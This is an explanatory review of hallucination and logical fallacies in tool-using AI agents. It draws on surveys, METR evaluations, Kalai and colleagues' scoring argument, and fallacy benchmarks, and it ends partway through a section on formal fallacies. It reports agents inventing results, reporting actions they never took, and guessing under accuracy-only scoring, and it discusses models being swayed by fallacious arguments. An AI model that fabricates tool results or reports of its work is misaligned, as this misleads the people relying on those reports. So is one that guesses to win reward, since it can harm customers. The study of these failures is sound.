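# Hallucination and logical fallacies as causes of error in tool-using AI agents

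## What hallucinations, fallacies and tool-using agents are

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it repeatedly chooses a tool, such as a database search or an email program, and reads what the tool returns. Language models are known to state things that are false or unsupported by the information they have been given, which researchers call hallucination, and to draw conclusions that do not follow, which logicians call fallacies. Because of these weaknesses, several writers on AI reliability expect agents to make mistakes when they act. How far that expectation is justified depends partly on how the terms are defined, and researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means.

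### Hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's use of the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations that had little or nothing to do with the source sentence. Work on summarisation then applied it to any statement in a summary that the document does not support, even a true one. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean factual error as well.

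A hallucination can be factually false or unfaithful to the input. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature makes a factual error, since Jon Fosse won it. If a model summarises an article about a company missing its revenue forecast and writes that the company beat the forecast, the summary is unfaithful to the input. Sometimes the two standards conflict. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. If someone asks where Holmes lives and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is true but contradicts the passage.

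Their remedy is to require anyone who uses the word to specify three things: a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view (which part of $W$ the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then marks each claim $c$ that the model makes in response to input $x$ as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is marked false. A claim that is merely unsupported is marked unknown and does not count. This is too narrow for agents, because an agent that emails a customer at an address found nowhere in the company's records has made an error even if the guess turns out to be right. The broader definition works better here, because it counts as a hallucination any output that a model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the model's input and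 tool results.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent hallucinations as failures of faithfulness. A reader can use general knowledge to spot a false claim about who won a Nobel Prize, but needs the record of an agent's work to tell whether the agent misread a search result.

### Logical fallacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Formal fallacies have an invalid logical form. For example, suppose an accounts system lists an invoice as open if the customer has not paid. It would be a formal fallacy to conclude from an open invoice that the customer has not paid, because the customer may have paid yesterday and the payment may not have reached the books yet. Informal fallacies rely on weak or irrelevant support, and finding the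 fault requires attention to the argument's content. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that unemployment fell in the fourth quarter because the government abolished the petrol tax in the second. Unemployment did fall after the tax was abolished, but new machinery or foreign demand might explain the fall just as well.

A hallucination is a flaw in a statement, while a fallacy is a flaw in how one statement supports another. Either can occur without the other. A model can reason validly from an invented premise to a false conclusion, or reason fallaciously from true premises and reach a true conclusion by luck. A fallacy can also produce a hallucination, when the model states a badly reasoned conclusion as fact although its evidence does not support it.

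Researchers differ on whether faulty reasoning counts as hallucination. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, lists reasoning errors separately from hallucinations, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) treats self-contradiction as a separate failure from hallucination. But *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) counts a broken chain of inference as one of five kinds of hallucination. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report quite different numbers of hallucinations.

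### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffolding, turns some of that text into action. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe the arrangement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its chosen action. The scaffolding executes the action, adds the action and its outcome to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next action. A tool call is an action written as a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The tool return is the result of the call, and the trajectory is the full record of reasoning, calls and returns on one task.

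*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop as a series of functions. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a belief state $b_t$, from which it forms a plan, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$. It then turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The action changes the true state of the environment from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ of the new state, which it uses to update its belief to $b_{t+1}$. The agent never has direct access to $s$, so everything it does depends on $b$, which may be wrong.

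Suppose that in early June a small company tells an agent to "find last month's unpaid invoices and email the customers." The agent has three tools, which search invoices, look up contact details and send email.

The goal is ambiguous, because "last month's invoices" could mean those the company issued in May or those that fell due in May. If the model picks the wrong reading without asking, the wrong customers will get the emails even if every later step is correct.

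An agent's "belief state" is the information on which its next output depends. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) divides an agent's memory into working memory, which is the text currently in front of the model, and long-term memory, which is what the model learned in training and whatever it can retrieve from outside. A hallucination can enter the belief state before any tool has run. For example, the model might write in its reasoning that the company gives customers thirty days to pay, when no document mentions a payment term.

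The agent plans to search for unpaid invoices, look up each customer, and write and send the emails. Fallacies cause errors mainly at this planning stage. If the model infers "not paid" from "open", the list would include customers who have already paid. Or the model might find that one customer paid the day after a reminder in April, conclude that the reminder caused the payment, and plan three reminders for everybody.

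Next the model turns the plan into a tool call, such as a search for invoices with the status "open" and dates from 1 to 31 May. Tool hallucination can occur at this step when the model names a tool that does not exist or invents a value for an argument, such as an email address put together from a customer's name and web domain.

Suppose there are fourteen unpaid invoices, and the search tool returns the first ten with a note that there is a second page. If the model overlooks the note, it has misread a correct result. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates such misreadings from errors in making the call. In its examples, a model reads a case date of 2018 as 2008, and a model reads only the first of five statutes that a search returns. The tool may also be at fault. If the database is out of date, an agent can report its contents faithfully and still email people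 who owe nothing.

The updated belief is that ten invoices are unpaid. The model bases its next plan on text that includes this belief, so four customers will not receive a reminder. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern, in which one mistaken assumption shapes later searching, planning and writing. The loop repeats for the addresses and then for the emails, until the agent stops and writes a final report. If the agent reports that every customer with an unpaid invoice has received a reminder, the report is false. The agent might even report sending emails for which the trajectory contains no tool call, which *Agent-Diff* classes as "action hallucination".

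### Where Lin and colleagues place agent hallucinations

In their survey, Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they occur. They identify five types, divide these into sub-types, and trace them to eighteen causes.

| Stage | What goes wrong | A case in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misunderstands the goal, splits it up badly, or makes a plausible plan that is illogical or unsupported | The plan leaves out a check for payments that arrived after the end of May |
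| Execution | The agent picks a non-existent or irrelevant tool, or gives wrong, missing or invented arguments | The agent calls a "list overdue customers" tool that the company does not have |
| Perception | The agent's observation departs from the actual environment | The agent reads 1,800 on a scanned invoice as 1,300 |
| Memorisation | The agent retrieves irrelevant or non-existent memories, or wrongly changes or deletes stored ones | Notes from April list a customer as overdue, and the agent treats them as current |
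| Communication | Agents that work together exchange inaccurate or fabricated information | A helper agent passes on a guessed address as a confirmed one |

The survey gives equally everyday examples. One agent, asked for sights in Kyoto, calls a tool that does not exist, although a suitable one is available under another name. Another chooses the right tool but adds a language setting that the tool does not have. A third, asked to cancel tomorrow morning's meetings, also cancels the afternoon's.

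Many software engineers would call that last case a bug or a misunderstanding, which shows how wide the category is. Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that come from overconfident behaviour at any of the five stages, and they describe them as endogenous, meaning that they arise within the agent. Most errors an agent makes by itself fit this description. But some of the causes they list come from outside the agent, such as vague user instructions, poor tool documentation and a distorted camera lens. They also list logical fallacies, in the form of conflicting rules and misidentified causes, as one source of bad plans. Their scheme therefore treats a fallacy as a cause of hallucination, whereas *Beyond Final Answers* treats it as a kind of hallucination.

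This definition is so wide that it makes "hallucination causes most agent errors" nearly true by stipulation. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an agent hallucinates when it has an incorrect belief about the state of its environment, as when it tries to click a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If its beliefs are correct but it chooses a poor action, it has made a planning error. An agent that correctly reads that a customer disputes an invoice, but sends a stern reminder anyway, has hallucinated under the first definition but not the second. *AgentHallu* (2026) derived its categories empirically, from 140 trajectories across seven agent frameworks, and divides hallucinations into planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use.

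### The argument from faulty text to faulty action

With the terms in place, the case for expecting agents to err can be written as premises and conclusions.

1. Language models hallucinate and reason fallaciously.
2. An agent's tool calls, its readings of tool returns and its reports are all outputs of a language model.
3. So some of those calls, readings and reports will be faulty.
4. Tool calls change things outside the conversation, often before any person has looked at them.
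5. So agents' errors will change the world.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that agent failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. If a chatbot invents an email address, someone may check it before using it, but an agent may send a customer's invoice to a stranger before anyone notices the error. Qiu and colleagues likewise warn that hallucinations in text can turn into incorrect or unsafe actions. Early reviews inferred that errors in text would lead to errors in action, but did not measure the effect. Barua (2024), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models*, describes how models make up content and infers that agents built on them will underperform, but presents no experiment that links the two.

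For a 2023 METR report, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up another language model on a rented server. They wrote that the agents often failed by "hallucinating results". One agent, which had to identify a company's new employees, made up names and email addresses. Another, which had to count the dogs in a photograph, decided to train its own image-recognition model and invented a dataset and access keys for it. Agents also made bad inferences, blaming invalid credentials for failures caused by a mistake in their code or missing software.

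Of the report's 48 runs, nine completed the task and three completed part of it. The report describes each of the remaining 36 in one line, mentioning hallucination in two cases and a repetitive loop in eight. One line has room for only the most conspicuous fault, so hallucination may have been more common, but these agents failed at least as visibly by getting stuck as by making things up. They also ran on models from early 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025.

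The five-step argument shows only that agents will sometimes err, which hardly anyone would dispute. People who cite hallucination rates as a warning about agents usually want to show more than that, and to do so they also need the premise, often unstated, that an error rate measured in text carries over to action.

Let $h$ be the share of a model's unaided answers that contain a hallucination, and $e$ the share of an agent's actions that go wrong because of one. Suppose that access to tools changes the hallucination rate from $h$ to $h'$, and that feedback lets the agent catch a fraction $c$ of the resulting errors before they take effect. Then $e = h'(1-c)$, so the hidden premise that $e$ is close to $h$, or at least rises and falls with it, may not hold. With invented figures, if $h$ is 10 per cent, tools lower the rate to 4 per cent and feedback catches half of the remaining errors, $e$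 is 2 per cent. But $h'$ might also be higher than $h$, because an agent has to produce things that a chatbot never does, such as tool names and arguments.

The case for a lower $h'$ is that tools supply facts. A model without tools cannot know which of a company's invoices are unpaid, so it would have to invent any list it gave. With a search tool, it only has to copy the list correctly. Liu and colleagues accept that retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read, greatly reduces hallucination on factual questions. They add that it barely helps when an agent runs code or navigates a website, because the truth there depends on the current state of a program, which no document contains. The invoice task involves both kinds of information, since the agent can look up which invoices are unpaid, but its own actions keep changing whether a reminder has gone out.

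$c$ may be high because agents get feedback. A call to a non-existent tool normally produces an error message, and the agent can try again. Kinniment and colleagues saw their agents recover from some mistakes, especially when the error messages were informative. But many faulty actions produce no error message. Qiu and colleagues point out that agent software often uses rules to block obvious execution errors, which makes hallucinations that pass the format check particularly risky. Vinay describes downstream tools working on fabricated information with no error signal. For example, if the agent emails an invoice to someone else's address by mistake, the email tool sends it and reports success.

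## Why language models hallucinate, and how often

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text how probable each possible next word is. In post-training, the company adjusts the model to give better answers. According to the paper, pretraining produces errors about facts that the text rarely mentions, and post-training fails to remove them because the tests that developers use reward guessing. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments.

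### How pretraining produces errors

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many documents. A private person's birthday might appear once, in an obituary, or not at all, and a model can't work it out from other text because birthdays follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling does follow patterns. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

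Their proof turns a question about generating text into one about classifying it. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements with an equal number of randomly chosen errors and asks which are which. Any language model can take this test. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

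$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with the share of real text that those statements make up.

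If the classifier marks an error as valid, the model has given that error a probability above $1/|E|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. If the classifier marks a valid statement as an error, the model has given that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the low-probability statements together still receive about as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can receive only a little of it, so most of it goes to errors.

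A birthday question with a fixed answer format has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, about half a per cent. If a perfectly calibrated model would misclassify 10 per cent of such statements, at least 19 per cent of those it generates will be wrong, and possibly far more.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If scaling all the high probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, further training should make that change. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, linked calibration to hallucination for facts without a pattern. The later work adds questions and the option of declining to answer. It also gives a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be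 at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

Some errors have causes other than rarity. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, because language models process text in chunks rather than letters. Models are known for inventing academic references too, even though most published papers appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

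### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", which would make it less calibrated but more truthful. On this account, the obstacle is how developers score their models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while abstaining scores 0. Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

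Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the examiner sets $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right then gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, while one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2. At exactly 75 per cent the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

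Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. Its later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, it would average about −2.1 points per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.5. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than both.

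Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent, but it also cut right answers from 49 to 42 per cent. Accuracy fell for all four models tested, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject the remedy. The researchers then used an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question. Under this rubric, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, though with no penalty the models had to pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

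### Objections to this account

The scoring argument proves that guessing is the best way to maximise a test score, but not that real models hallucinate for this reason. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, so a company can train a model to abstain even while popular benchmarks reward guessing. Those incentives may still make abstention less attractive to developers.

The open-rubric experiment raises a further doubt about the account. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. They answered too often despite being told the penalty, which means they also misjudged how likely they were to be right. Defenders of the account can reply that a sentence in a question is unlikely to undo habits formed over months of training on accuracy. The experiment cannot settle this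 because it changed the prompts but not the training.

A more radical objection is that no change in scoring can help, because hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Cossio (2025) sets out the argument from computability theory in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Given a list of every version of a language model that training could produce, one can construct a function that disagrees with each version on at least one input. Every model therefore hallucinates with respect to some function. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, though it would be of limited use.

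The two sides define hallucination differently. The computability proof allows only one correct output for each input, so it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that declines whatever it cannot answer. The proof also doesn't show how often a model would fail on questions that people actually ask.

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy and web search alone will not eliminate hallucination, though others expect them to. Some questions will always lack a findable answer, and accuracy scoring rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing. They concede that their proposal has a practical weakness, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

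The account is also less complete than its title suggests. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which the commentary *Paper close reading* notes is a specific definition. Its argument about guessing fits well when a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, but less well when a model has the right document and misreports it, which is a common error.

### How often models hallucinate

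Hallucination rates for a single family of models range from about 1 per cent to more than 70, depending on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 models got around 1 per cent of their claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 got about 44 per cent of questions wrong. On HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, its hallucination rate was 71.8 per cent.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to stay difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge extracts individual claims, looks for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if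 the citation is wrong or the source does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. For programming, the judge instead counts a whole reply as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, function or argument. Faulty reasoning does not count as a hallucination in any of the four subjects.

The table gives the percentages for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

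| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. It did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus 4.5 on programming. The averages are only a rough guide because they combine rates measured per claim in three subjects with a rate measured per reply in the fourth.

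Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with wrong references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent on the research questions, but the share not supported by the source fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Unsupported content from Opus 4.5 fell further, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDF papers, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's abstract may make up what the rest of the paper says.

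The judge is a language model and makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 research claims, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the effect of search on the research and medical questions is far too large to be judging error.

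HalluHard also offers some evidence that models guess when they have partial knowledge. In a separate set of 350 short questions, models often gave wrong answers about obscure but real artworks and papers. They declined to answer more often when the researchers had made up the artwork or paper. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to give a guess some chance of being right, but none of an invented one.

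Newer models do very well on some tests. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, an August 2026 test on a commercial website, asked models for a figure that a long document did not contain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, avoided inventing evidence on all 204 questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 per cent. These results are weak evidence of how the same models would do on HalluHard, where the answer usually exists and the difficulty is reporting it correctly.

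*HalluWorld* (2026) measures hallucination against a reference world in which the benchmark's designers set the facts. On its hardest items, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8 per cent, both with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5 per cent. The designers chose these items because many models failed them, so the figures overstate the rate on the benchmark as a whole, but they are no evidence that newer models are always more reliable.

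Accuracy figures don't show how often a model hallucinates, because they count a declined question the same as a wrong answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 per cent of questions correctly from memory, against 30.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini was also far more accurate in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, but the two models gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, 28 and 30 per cent. Their accuracy differed mainly because Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, while Gemini declined almost none.

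### What the account predicts for agents

Benchmarks for agents usually check whether the agent completed the task. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs faults in real software projects and passes if its repair satisfies the project's tests. An agent that says it cannot find the fault gets the same score as one that submits a useless repair, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. If developers train agents on tasks scored this way, Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that the agents will guess in their tool calls, just as chatbots guess in their answers.

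Suppose an agent has to email customers about unpaid invoices, but the records contain no address for one of them. The agent could guess an address from the customer's name and web domain. If the guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and training gives a reward of 1 for a delivered reminder and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 on average and honestly reporting the missing address earns 0. With a penalty of 3 for emailing a stranger, guessing would earn $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ on average, and the agent would do better to report the problem.

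Error messages can make guessing even more attractive. If a wrong guess only produces an error and the agent can try again without penalty, three independent guesses with a 30 per cent chance each give a 66 per cent chance that at least one is right. Repeated guessing does little harm when the agent is looking for a tool's name, but it could do serious harm when each attempt changes a record.

If the contact list contains the address, looking it up scores better than guessing under either scoring rule, so the account predicts guesses mainly where the information, the tool or the permission is missing. It is much less useful for predicting whether an agent will read the list correctly.

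The programming questions in HalluHard come closest to testing the prediction in text, because a function call in code, like a tool call, has a name and arguments. Invented function calls, which include invented arguments for real functions, were more common there than invented packages or imports. But the models tested had to recall the functions, whereas an agent normally receives a list of its tools and the arguments they accept. An agent should therefore have a lower error rate on tool calls, provided the list includes a tool that fits the task.

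## What has been shown about logical fallacies in language models

Bad reasoning, like hallucination, is a reason to expect agents to err. Writers often treat three separate findings about it as one: that language models commit fallacies, fail to detect them, and are persuaded by them. Suppose a customer pays the day after a reminder. A model commits a fallacy if it writes in its plan that the reminder must have caused the payment. It fails to detect the fallacy if it answers yes when asked whether that argument is sound. It is persuaded by the fallacy if it first answers that the cause is unknown, then changes its answer because someone keeps pressing the argument.

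An agent's plans depend mostly on whether it commits fallacies. If it accepts them, a fallacious argument in an email or web page can mislead it. A developer who uses one model to check another's work needs the checking model to detect them.

### Fallacies that persuade models

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on persuasion in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* One model, the persuader, had up to ten rounds to convince another, the debater, of a claim such as "It should be illegal to declaw your cat". The persuader was always GPT-3.5, and the debater was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The 200 claims came in opposing pairs on 100 topics, and the models debated each one under three conditions. In the first, the persuader argued logically and alone. In the second, a helper model rewrote its messages to include fallacies. In the third, a helper improved the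 messages without adding fallacies, to control for any effect of having a helper at all. A separate model judged whether the debater had been convinced.

According to the paper, fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41 per cent more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69 per cent more often. The paper's underlying rates give different figures. GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing with 37 per cent of claims after fallacious arguments and 29 per cent after logical ones, which is 28 per cent more. For GPT-4 the rates were 67 and 37 per cent, which is 81 per cent more. Both sets of figures show that fallacious arguments convinced the models more often. The comparison between helpers supports this for GPT-4, as the fallacious helper succeeded where the logical one failed on 28 per cent of claims, while the reverse happened on less than 1 per cent.

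The debater is judging someone else's arguments, and the score depends only on whether it ends up agreeing, so none of this measures how often models commit fallacies. Agreeing may not even have been a mistake, since there is no correct answer about declawing cats. The helper's list of permitted fallacies also included "false information", so a debater that changed its mind because it believed an invented fact may have reasoned well from bad information.

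*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 questions with known answers, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). Each question comes with about ten arguments for a wrong answer, each built around a different fallacy. The model first has to answer the question correctly. It then reads the false claim without an argument, for example that the answer is silicon, and the test continues only if the model doesn't accept it. The model then faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument, with the original question repeated after each. The score is the share of these cases in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer by the end.

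The table gives that share as a percentage, averaged over LoFa's four question sets. The paper's summary row contains a few minor errors. Equivocation means changing a word's meaning partway through an argument, and a straw man is a distorted version of the opposing view.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Hasty generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
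| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 26 | 44 | 59 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77 | 29 | 57 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 56 | 59 | 40 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 67 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 94 |

Larger and newer models resisted fallacies better overall, but size made little difference to how well Llama models resisted equivocation. On one set of questions, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

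As with the debate experiment, LoFa's scores can't separate susceptibility to bad logic from susceptibility to false evidence. DeepSeek-R1 invented supporting "facts" to make the fallacious arguments persuasive, and there was no comparison with arguments that reasoned validly from the same invented facts. The models are also old for a 2026 paper. Shen and colleagues tested the GPT models in mid-2025, when both were already well behind the best available.

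### Fallacies that models commit

*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models commit fallacies in arguments they write themselves. Each model argued an assigned side on 100 topics. GPT-4, acting as judge, found a fallacy in 21 per cent of ChatGPT's arguments, 38 per cent of Mistral 7B's and 55 per cent of Llama-2 7B's. When the prompt defined the fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them, the rates fell to 14, 18 and 21 per cent respectively. This suggests that the models could avoid many of the fallacies they commit by default.

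These rates seem to depend quite a lot on the task. The study concentrated on short arguments, typically 5 to 20 words long in its main dataset, which leaves little room for evidence. A one-line argument easily looks like an overgeneralisation, which was by far the most common fallacy in the main tests. A version of Llama-2 that the researchers had trained on such arguments produced fallacies 34.5 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of topic and 58 per cent of the time on topics from another source.

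The figures also depend on GPT-4's judgement. Mouchel and colleagues showed its verdicts to three human annotators per argument, and the majority agreed with GPT-4 in 95.5 per cent of cases. The annotators saw each verdict before responding, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right. Two annotators gave the same response about 82 per cent of the time, based on the reported kappa of 0.64 (where zero is chance agreement). When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant reasoning more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often labelled mistaken causes as overgeneralisations.

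Like the 2023 debates, these results are dated. They describe short persuasive texts written by models released in 2023 or earlier, and they do not measure how often an agent in late 2026 reasons fallaciously during a task such as processing an invoice.

### Fallacies that models fail to detect

Most research on detection asks a model to name the type of fallacy in a passage. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies*, found that small models that could consult a similar past example did better than Codex, a much larger OpenAI model. But the small models' scores fell by more than half on arguments about climate change, which their training had not covered. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, found that GPT-4 named the right type between 18 and 60 per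 cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Accuracy rose to between 40 and 86 per cent when a model first generated extra context, such as a counterargument and the speaker's goal. The 86 per cent figure apparently comes from a test set of only 14 arguments.

A model that gives a fallacy the wrong label may still have detected that the argument is flawed. In one error from *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks, a Llama model detected a flaw in an appeal to emotion but labeled it a false dilemma.

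Models can also make the opposite error and see a fallacy in a good argument. Citing an expert is often a good way to argue, but it is a fallacy when the person cited is not an expert on the subject. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) points out that existing test sets contain hardly any good arguments of this sort. Annotators found three in a sample of 183 supposedly non-fallacious items. A detector can therefore score well by flagging every appeal to an expert, without checking who the expert is.

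Singh and colleagues had a model write the missing arguments, and three human annotators found 67 of a sample of 72 to be valid. A small model trained to detect fallacies flagged 17 per cent of the ordinary non-fallacious arguments as fallacious, and 59 per cent of the model-written ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a far more capable model without that training, flagged 24 per cent of the ordinary arguments and 38 per cent of the new ones. The result depends on the wording of the task, since Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary ones when asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not which fallacy it contained.

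This matters for the fallacy counts, because GPT-4 worked from a list of fallacy types there too. Let $r$ be the true share of fallacious arguments, $s$ the share of fallacies that the judge catches and $f$ the share of good arguments that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m = sr + f(1-r)$$

ChatGPT's measured fallacy rate of 21 per cent could be far from the true rate. If GPT-4 caught 90 per cent of fallacies and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of good arguments (both invented figures), a true rate of only 8 per cent would produce a measured rate of 21 per cent. Singh and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so their results can't be used to correct ChatGPT's figure.

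### Syllogisms and conditionals

Formal fallacies are easier to study, because the form of an argument settles whether it is valid and no judge is needed. Take the faulty step from "open" to "not paid" in the invoice task. Let $P$ stand for "the customer has not paid" and $Q$ for "the invoice is open". Affirming the consequent is the inference

$$P \rightarrow Q, \quad Q \quad \therefore \quad P$$

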